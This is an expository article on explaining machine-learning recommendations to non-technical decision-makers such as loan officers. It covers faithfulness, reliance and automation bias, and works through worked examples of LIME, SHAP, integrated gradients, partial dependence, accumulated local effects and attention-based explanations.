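# Explaining automated recommendations to non-technical decision-makers: methods, faithfulness, understanding and reliance

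## Automated recommendations and the people who act on them

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction, score or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Banks use these systems to rate borrowers, and hospitals use them to flag patients whose condition may worsen. Fraud teams use them to choose which transactions to look into first, and child-welfare agencies do the same with reports about families. The score usually comes from a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from past cases. Often even the model's developers cannot tell from those rules why one applicant scored 43 and another 61. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such scores, with the explanation shown beside the score.

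The reader of that explanation is often a non-technical decision-maker, someone who acts on a system's advice without training in machine learning. The term covers lay people, but also doctors, fraud analysts and caseworkers who know far more about their cases than any developer does. There is much less research on whether explanations help these people than on how to produce explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of academic literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they identified only 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation with people. A keyword search will miss some, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

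### The loan officer's screen

In an example from the study materials of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a customer asks a finance company for a higher credit limit. The company's system computes a creditworthiness score from 0 to 100 using six inputs, called features, about the customer's finances. These include the share of available credit already in use, the months since the last credit application and the percentage of repayments made on time. A score of 50 or more means approval, and a lower score means refusal.

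A loan officer's screen might show an applicant's file, a score of 43 and a small chart. The chart starts from the average applicant's score of 52, subtracts 11 points for credit already in use and 4 for a recent application, and adds 6 for punctual repayment. This is a feature attribution, which explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. The officer can accept the score and decline the request, or override the score.

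In the bank lending process that *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes, a scorecard adds up points for a borrower's characteristics and converts the total into a preliminary risk rating. A loan officer then reviews that rating, along with information the scorecard may have left out, and sets the final one. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), an officer might weigh a recent job change or a temporary hardship. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants similarly saw a model's prediction when deciding whether to accept or reject loan requests. One group also saw how much each of the applicant's attributes had contributed to the prediction.

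### Decision-makers and developers

Explanation methods have mostly served the people who build models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. The most common readers of explanations were machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. Other readers included loan officers, content moderators and insurance risk analysts. An engineer looking for faults can examine thousands of cases and then change the model, whereas a loan officer is dealing with a single applicant and cannot change the model.

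Different people have different questions about the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the example of a bank. The loan officer wants to know whether a recommendation is justified, and might learn more from similar past applicants than from a chart of features. A rejected applicant wants to know what he could change. Both need a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A bank executive or a regulator wants a global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour, while a developer wants to find where its predictions are uncertain.

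Later work makes the same distinction. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), experts in a field such as medicine or lending mainly want to know whether they can trust an output and whether it fits what they already know. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that clinicians and analysts need formats they can read quickly, whereas developers often prefer low-level numbers. The tools do not yet seem to meet these needs. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) finds that mainstream methods still tend to treat the user as "an idealized technical peer", and warns that dense information about a model can overload other users.

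### Faithful, understood, useful

When someone calls an explanation "good", they may mean that it describes the model truthfully, that its readers understand it, or that it helps them make better decisions. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can be entirely faithful to a model that is wrong about an applicant. Comprehension is what a person can correctly infer from an explanation. Researchers have to test it, because people often believe they have understood an explanation when their picture of the model is incomplete.

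An explanation can be faithful without being understandable or useful. Suppose the bank's model is a weighted sum with several hundred terms, and the officer's screen shows every weight. The list is exact, but she cannot tell from it what drove this applicant's score, and it doesn't help her decide. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use much the same example of a faithful explanation that takes too much effort to check.

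An explanation can also be clear without being faithful or helpful. In place of the chart, the officer might instead see one sentence saying that the applicant's income is unstable. A separate text generator wrote it using phrases learned from old case notes, without access to the model's workings. The officer understands the sentence, but the model never used income. The score is also wrong, and the sentence settles her doubts about it. A comprehension test that covered only the sentence's wording would not reveal that she misunderstands the model.

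An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful or understood. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical example for a system that classifies text. The explanation highlights random meaningful words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation suspicious, reject the advice and make better decisions. But the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer, so whatever users now believe about its reasoning is false. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that better decisions cannot establish faithfulness. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because they would already have to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

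An explanation can be faithful in a narrow sense and still mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the same two researchers examined systems in which one part selects some words of a text and another part predicts from those words alone. A reader will assume that the meaning of the words decided the prediction, but the predictor could instead be using their position or the number of commas. For one system, a separate program that saw only the positions of the selected words could predict the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried information that the system could have used, and nothing in the method prevented it from doing so, though the result does not prove that it did.

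### Reliance and trust

Reliance is what the officer does with the score. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found that researchers still measure appropriate reliance in several ways, all of which depend on whether the advice was correct.

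Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcome. If a loan officer follows the model's recommendation on two applications with identical features and scores, one borrower may later default while the other repays. By the usual definition, she relied on the model appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. They would instead ask whether she deferred to the model when she could expect it to do better than she would. This standard is fairer to the person being judged but harder to apply, because it requires estimating how well both she and the model handle cases of this kind. Judging by outcome requires only the right answers, which experimenters generally already know.

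Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition, the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission, as when the officer declines a sound applicant because the score is low, and errors of omission, as when she misses a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people fail to consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and defer anyway. Over-reliance can also occur without either form, as when an officer checks carefully but still accepts a wrong recommendation.

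Automation bias can have large effects. In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations often fail to reduce the bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians showed the same bias with a newer kind of system, a language model.

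Unlike reliance, trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help when one is uncertain and has something to lose. An officer may distrust the score and follow it anyway because every override means paperwork. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that confusing trust with reliance has muddled the research. For example, one experiment reported that explanations increased "trust", which it measured as the share of predictions that people followed. Another measured "trust" with a questionnaire and reported no effect. These results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

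People's stated trust in a system and their reliance on it tend to go together, but only loosely. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that questionnaire answers and behaviour diverged in several studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of .425 between participants' stated reliance on a system and how often they followed its advice, which means that stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A bank whose officers say in a survey that they trust a new system therefore still knows rather little about how they use it.

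The most demanding standard is complementary performance, which requires the person and the system together to decide better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists an income-prediction experiment that fell short of this standard. People alone were right 65% of the time, the model alone 75%, and the two together 73%, so people did better with the model's help but still not as well as the model alone.

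Appropriate reliance does not guarantee a good result either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether a model is right, and who solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. If the model is right 10% of the time, the person who is 80% accurate alone would get 82% of answers right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while the person who is 50% accurate alone would get only 55%.

### Two hopes and a worry

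People who add explanations to a decision support system hope that the officer will catch errors, because she will doubt a score if the chart shows that it depends heavily on something irrelevant. They also hope that she will accept sound advice she would otherwise have rejected, because she can now see reasons for it.

Explanations help a loan officer catch wrong scores only when the reasons given look wrong, and often they do not, because a model can reach a bad conclusion from credible facts. For example, heavy use of credit is a sensible reason to mark an applicant down, but the score may be too low if the applicant has just paid for a funeral and will clear the debt next month. A correct score may also come with an explanation that looks strange, and an officer who rejects the score for that reason makes the decision worse.

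The main worry is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In experiments with 1,626 participants, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The concern still applies to models newer than those of 2020. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language made people more likely to follow advice, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

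Even so, appropriate reliance in that experiment rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. This can happen when people accept more recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad. Suppose the score is right for 80 of 100 applicants and the officer accepts it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 56 correct scores and overrides 6 incorrect ones, making 62 good decisions. If an explanation raises her acceptance rate to 80% for both correct and incorrect scores, she accepts 64 correct scores and overrides 4 incorrect ones, making 68 good decisions. She also accepts 16 incorrect scores, up from 14.

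### What each kind of evidence can show

- Mathematical analysis can prove what a method must do, or can never do, for every model that meets the stated assumptions. No theorem settles how an officer will read the result.
- Computer tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, for instance by removing the features it ranks highest and checking whether the score moves. They are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones, and they provide no evidence of comprehension.
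- Experiments with lay people can isolate the effect of an explanation on understanding or on decisions. Whether the effect carries over to trained staff is uncertain: 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and 7 simulated the AI.
- Experiments with professionals come closer to real work, but experts are hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues found a number of papers that had tested an explanation on only two or three of them.
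- Pooled results can show whether an effect holds across many experiments. They inherit any weakness that the experiments share, and an average can hide help in one task and harm in another.
- Observation of systems in use shows what officers do with real applicants, including whether they look at the explanation. Without a comparison group it can rarely show that the explanation made the difference, and a bank seldom learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

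## How feature attributions, partial dependence plots and attention displays are made

A model with two inputs is enough to show how these explanations work. Suppose a bank scores the risk of lending to an applicant with this formula:

risk = 10 + 20A + 10B + 20AB

A is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. B is 1 if the applicant recently started their current job and 0 if not. A high score is bad here, whereas a high creditworthiness score on the loan officer's screen is good. The last term adds 20 points only when A and B are both 1. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of a missed payment depends on how long the applicant has been in the job.

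| Missed payment (A) | Short job tenure (B) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 |

An applicant with both a missed payment and a short tenure scores 60, which is 50 points more than an applicant with neither. The table supports two answers to how many of those 50 points come from the missed payment. A missed payment adds 20 points for people with a long tenure (from 10 to 30) and 40 points for people with a short tenure (from 20 to 60). A feature attribution gives the missed payment only one number, so every attribution method needs a rule for combining the two.

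### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works with any model, because it needs only the scores that the model returns. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. For a text the parts are words, for an image they are patches of similar pixels, and for a loan applicant they could be facts such as the missed payment.
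2. Create variants of the case by removing parts at random, and run each variant through the model to get its score.
3. Give each variant z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real case x. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Pick a small number of parts, K, and fit a weighted sum g of those parts to the model's scores f. The fit minimises Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², so errors on nearby variants count the most.

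The coefficients of the fitted sum are the explanation.

For the toy model, suppose the sample contains each of the four applicants in the table once, and the weight is divided by four for each fact that differs from the real applicant's. The real applicant then has a weight of 1, the two applicants who differ in one fact have 1/4 each, and the applicant with neither fact has 1/16. The best fit is −2.8 + 36A + 26B, so the officer would see 36 points for the missed payment and 26 for the short tenure. The fitted sum gives the real applicant 59.2, slightly less than the true 60.

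A different σ would have produced different coefficients. They would be 30 and 20 if all four applicants had equal weight, and would approach 40 and 30, the drops in score from removing each fact alone, if the weight fell off very steeply. The data do not determine the right σ, and in practice people choose it by rule of thumb. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same applicant can also give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves several such sources of uncertainty, and warned against overlooking them.

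The display is usually a bar chart with one bar per feature, coloured by direction. For a text, the same colours also highlight the words in the passage. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the chart shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Such a display can reveal problems that an accuracy figure does not. In another example, a model classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

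A reader can conclude from the loan chart that, for applicants very similar to this one, the score behaves roughly as if a missed payment added 36 points. The chart does not support conclusions about other applicants. For the applicant with neither fact, the fitted sum is −2.8, but the true score is 10. A missing bar is also only weak evidence that a feature did not matter, because a screen with room for only one feature would show the officer 36 points for the missed payment and nothing about job tenure.

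Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist when the model's behaviour is far from a straight line even near the case. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled variants and showing the user the result. The choice of parts can also rule out the true explanation. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, selecting patches of the image cannot show that.

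### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. To apply it to a prediction, one starts from a baseline score, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change that it causes. Because the credit depends on the order, one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. With an applicant who has neither fact as the baseline, the toy model gives:

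| Order | Credit to missed payment | Credit to short tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Short tenure first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50, exactly the gap between the baseline score of 10 and the applicant's 60.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the general rule in this form, as the average of a feature's impact over all orders. A more common formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

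φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Within the sum, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is 1/2 for both the empty set and the set containing the other feature, so the Shapley value of the missed payment is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30.

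*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods based on this rule. It showed that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the attributions and the baseline must add up to the model's score. Second, an absent feature must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee these conditions, as the fitted score of 59.2 illustrates.

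In the toy model, "absent" means that A or B is 0. In practice, people fill in an absent feature with values from background data, and the choice of data changes the attributions. The loan officer's chart started from 52 because its baseline was the average applicant.

The rule shares an interaction equally between the features involved, and there is some evidence that people find this natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described a patient whose disease risk rose from 20 to 80 because they had both a cough and a fever. When 34 people were asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, the most popular answer was an equal split. But the two symptoms played identical roles, so the result is weak evidence for how people would judge cases like the loan applicant's, where one feature matters more.

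Calculating the values exactly is expensive. The loan officer's system has six features, which means 720 orders and 64 combinations of known features. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's scores, but it gives a combination with s known features the weight

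π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, so the fit has to match both the baseline and the actual score. In the toy model this fixes the baseline at 10 and the sum of the two attributions at 50. The two remaining applicants have equal weight, and the best fit to their scores of 30 and 20 is again 30 for the missed payment and 20 for the short tenure.

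With six features, a combination has a weight of 1/6 if one or five features are known, 1/24 if two or four are known, and 1/36 if three are known. Combinations with one known feature therefore count as much as those with five, whereas LIME gives less weight to a variant the further it is from the real case. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP method calculates exact values and can explain a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

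Shapley values remain the usual choice for models that work on tables of data, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls them the de facto standard. The screen its fraud analysts use is typical. It shows the model's score, that score's percentile, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few short written reasons derived from those values. Other screens, including the loan officer's, arrange the bars as steps from the baseline to the score. For a global explanation, analysts often average the size of each feature's Shapley values over many cases and rank the features by that average.

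An officer who sees "missed payment: +30" can conclude that the method credits 30 of the 50 points above the baseline to the missed payment. But changing this one fact would not move any applicant's score by 30. Without the missed payment, this applicant's score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20. For someone with a long tenure, a missed payment adds only 20.

Lundberg and colleagues also developed a version that shows interactions separately. For this applicant, it would assign 20 points to the missed payment by itself, 10 to the short tenure by itself and 20 to the combination. These three numbers fully describe the toy model's behaviour for this applicant, but the officer has one more number to read. With six features, there would be 15 pairs and far more to read.

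### Integrated gradients

Attributions for neural networks can also be based on gradients, which the software that trains these networks already calculates. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. The simplest attribution is the gradient at the applicant's actual values, but this can miss important features. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the score is above 0.

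Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline to the actual input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and averages the gradient for each input over that line. It then multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

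IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F / ∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

F is the model, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real case.

Applying this to the toy model requires treating A and B as numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1. At the point α, both equal α. The gradient for the missed payment is 20 + 20B, or 20 + 20α, so it rises steadily from 20 to 40 and averages 30. The gradient for short tenure is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. The attributions again add up to 50, because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score.

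Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. With 20 steps, their formula gives 30.5 and 20.5 for the loan applicant, which add up to 51, while the true difference is 50. The researchers recommend that developers always compare the total with the true difference and add steps if the two do not match.

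Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for this applicant, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because it limits the output at every point on the line. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their general type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that single out integrated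 gradients within a class of methods.

The method suits images better than loan files, because a pixel can be half as bright but an applicant cannot have half a missed payment. It does not suit decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and have a gradient of zero between them. The baseline for an image is often completely black, and for a text it is usually a set of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word.

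The result usually appears as a heatmap over the image, or as coloured words. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They coloured pixels green if they raised the predicted grade and red if they lowered it. The coloured pixels clustered on what seemed to be lesions, with green around the edges and red inside. A doctor can tell from the heatmap that these pixels moved the score compared with a black image, but not whether the network was responding to lesions specifically or to any similar sharp boundary.

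Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. When something disturbs one component of a transformer, later components can compensate for it, and integrated gradients may then understate how much that component matters (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*).

### Partial dependence plots

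A partial dependence plot is a global explanation. It shows how the model's average score changes as one feature takes different values. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy function approximation*. To draw one for the missed payment, the bank takes its file of past applicants and sets A to 0 for all of them, leaving their other features as they are. It runs the altered file through the model and averages the scores. It then does the same with A set to 1. In symbols, the height of the curve at the value a is

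PD(a) = (1/N) × Σ f(a, other features of applicant i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all N applicants.

Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a short tenure. With A at 0, half the applicants score 10 and half score 20, for an average of 15. With A at 1, half score 30 and half score 60, for an average of 45. The plot goes from 15 to 45. A yes-or-no feature gives only two points, but a feature such as the share of available credit in use would give a curve. Small marks along the bottom often show where most applicants lie.

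A reader of this plot may conclude that giving every applicant in the file a missed payment would raise the model's average score by 30. That could interest a bank executive or a regulator, but it is less useful to the loan officer, because the plot is the same for every applicant.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each applicant, using the same calculations as the partial dependence plot but without the averaging. In the toy example, half of the curves rise from 10 to 30 and the other half from 20 to 60. Each applicant's curve therefore rises by 20 or 40, and the average rise of 30 describes none of them. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest shifting the curves so that they all start at zero, which makes differences in slope easier to see. The loan curves would then form two lines, one ending at 20 and the other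 at 40.

The average can hide much more than this. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which raising one feature increased the outcome for about half and decreased it for the rest. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on this data was almost flat, which suggested that the feature did not matter. The individual curves formed two groups of steep lines sloping in opposite directions.

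They found a milder version of the same pattern in a model of house prices in Boston. On average, the age of the homes in a district had little effect on the predicted price. But when they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they saw that age tended to raise the prediction in districts with larger homes and lower it in districts with smaller ones. Such a plot is harder to read than a single line, and with thousands of applicants the curves can merge into a solid band unless the analyst draws only some of them.

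### Accumulated local effects

Both partial dependence plots and individual curves require the model to score combinations of features that may never occur, such as a very low income with a very high credit limit. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version Apley and Zhu, 2020) proposed an alternative called accumulated local effects, which moves each applicant's feature only a short distance from its real value.

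Suppose the feature is the share of available credit in use. The analyst divides its range into intervals, usually with about the same number of applicants in each. For everyone who really uses between 40% and 50% of their credit, the analyst calculates the score at 50% and at 40%, keeps that person's other features fixed, and subtracts one from the other. The average of these differences might be 3 points. If the average for the interval from 50% to 60% is 5 points, the curve climbs by 3 and then by another 5, or 8 in total. The formula adds up these steps:

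ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(upper edge of k, other features of i) − f(lower edge of k, other features of i) ] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals k up to the one that contains x, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ applicants in each. The constant shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the applicants. Only changes in the curve's height can therefore be interpreted, and a height of 8 does not mean a predicted score of 8.

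Subtraction keeps the other features from distorting the result. If people who use much of their credit also tend to have low incomes, comparing their average score with that of light users would mix the two effects. This method compares each person only with a slightly altered version of themselves, so their income cancels out as long as it does not interact with credit use. It also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence, which takes 25 times as many for a plot with 50 points.

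The accumulated local effects curve is still an average, so it can hide opposite effects within an interval, as a partial dependence plot can. It is also harder to interpret when features both interact and are correlated. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two positively correlated features, each with an average of zero. The partial dependence plot is flat, while the accumulated local effects curve is U-shaped. He does not think either is clearly the better description, and he advises against reading single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

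### Attention displays

For text, many systems highlight words by their attention weights, which are numbers the network already calculates to process the text. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. They suggested that attention might also have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret.

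When the network updates its representation of one word, it draws on the other words in the text. It first calculates a score for each of them by comparing two learned lists of numbers, a "query" for the word being updated and a "key" for the other word. It then turns the scores s into weights with a function called softmax:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

All the weights are positive and they add up to 1. Finally, the network multiplies each word's "value", a third learned list of numbers, by its weight and adds up the results:

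output = Σⱼ αⱼ × vⱼ

Suppose a bank's model reads the case note "rent arrears cleared", and each word's value is a single number that raises or lowers the risk score. The attention scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rent | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| arrears | 1 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| cleared | 0 | 0.09 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

A display of the attention weights would highlight "rent" most strongly, but "arrears" contributes more than three times as much to the output because its value is ten times larger. The display also cannot show that "cleared" lowers the output, because attention weights are never negative.

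This happens in real networks too. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the language model BERT. Full stops, commas and the special marker that separates passages received very large attention weights, but their values were so small that they contributed little to the output. They therefore recommend measuring the size of the weighted value instead of the weight alone. That measure would rank "arrears" first in the case note, but because a size has no sign, it would not show that "cleared" lowers the score.

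A real transformer also has many sets of attention weights for the same text, because it computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats this over a stack of layers. The original design had eight heads in each layer and six layers in each of its two halves. Designers must therefore choose which weights to display. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, took the last layer of a model that sorts medical articles and averaged the weights over its heads. They showed medical experts the result in three ways: a darker background behind important words, darker text for those words, or a bar below each word. By the last layer, however, the network has mixed information from the whole text into its representation of every word, so a high weight on "rent" may partly reflect information that came from "arrears".

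A reader can conclude from such a display that the network gave these words large weights in the layers and heads shown. Researchers disagree about whether those weights also explain the prediction.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined attention with gradients to show which words support a particular prediction. For every attention weight, their method calculates how much the score for that prediction would change if the weight changed slightly. It multiplies this gradient by a measure of relevance, which it obtains by tracing the final score backwards through the network. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and multiplies the results for all the layers together:

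Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

C = Ā⁽¹⁾ × Ā⁽²⁾ × … × Ā⁽ᴮ⁾

Here A is the table of attention weights in one layer, ∇A holds their gradients and R holds their relevance. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means keeping only positive results. Adding the identity matrix, I, accounts for each layer also passing on its input directly. One row of the final table, C, contains a number for each word's influence on the prediction, and the display uses that row to highlight the text.

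The case note example has one head and one layer, and the gradient for each attention weight is the word's value. Using the attention weight itself as the relevance gives products of 0.07 for "rent", 0.24 for "arrears" and −0.05 for "cleared". The display would highlight "arrears" strongly and "rent" faintly, which matches their contributions much better than the attention weights did. It would not highlight "cleared", because the method discards negative products. An officer therefore cannot tell whether an unhighlighted word was irrelevant or counted in the applicant's favour. To find out, she would need a second display for the opposite prediction, which this method can provide. Chefer and colleagues point out that an earlier technique, which multiplies the attention weights across layers, gives the same picture for every prediction.

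The method is also fast. Fan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to explain 137,778 predictions of whether a hospital patient would die. KernelSHAP would need about 300 hours and LIME about 64. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They conclude that KernelSHAP and LIME are impractical for this kind of work. This is true for a hospital auditing its whole patient population, but by the same figures, a doctor looking at one patient would wait about eight seconds for KernelSHAP and less than two for LIME.

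## What mathematical analysis shows about these explanations

The explanations described so far are calculations with exact definitions, so researchers can prove some of their properties without an experiment. A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, and several of the results below depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions takes v(S), the score when only the features in S are known, as given. But a credit model cannot leave an input blank, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the unknown features. There are three main choices:

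| Definition | What replaces an absent feature | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One chosen reference value, such as zero or the average | f(x_S, b) |
| Marginal | Values from past applicants picked at random | E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] |
| Conditional | Values from past applicants who share the known features | E[ f(x_S, X_rest), given X_S = x_S ] |

Here x_S is the applicant's known values, b is the reference values, X_rest is the remaining features, and E is an average over the background data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions. One draws missing values evenly from the whole possible range, and another uses only past cases that received a particular kind of score.

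Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which the marginal and conditional versions disagree. To adapt the example to the bank, suppose it has two records of whether an applicant has missed a payment, x1 from its own files and x2 from a credit bureau. The records always agree, and half of all applicants have a 1 in both. The model is f = x1, so it does not use x2. The average score is 0.5 and an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1 scores 1, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.5.

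| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the marginal version, x1 comes from random applicants when only x2 is known, so the average stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, everyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so the average is 1.

In the marginal version, x1 therefore adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, half the credit, even though the model ignores x2. With a fixed baseline, the attributions are 1 and 0 if the reference applicant has no missed payment, and 0 and 0 if the reference applicant has one.

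All of these are correct Shapley values. The rule that an irrelevant feature gets zero applies to v, and in the conditional version of v, knowing x2 changes the expected score.

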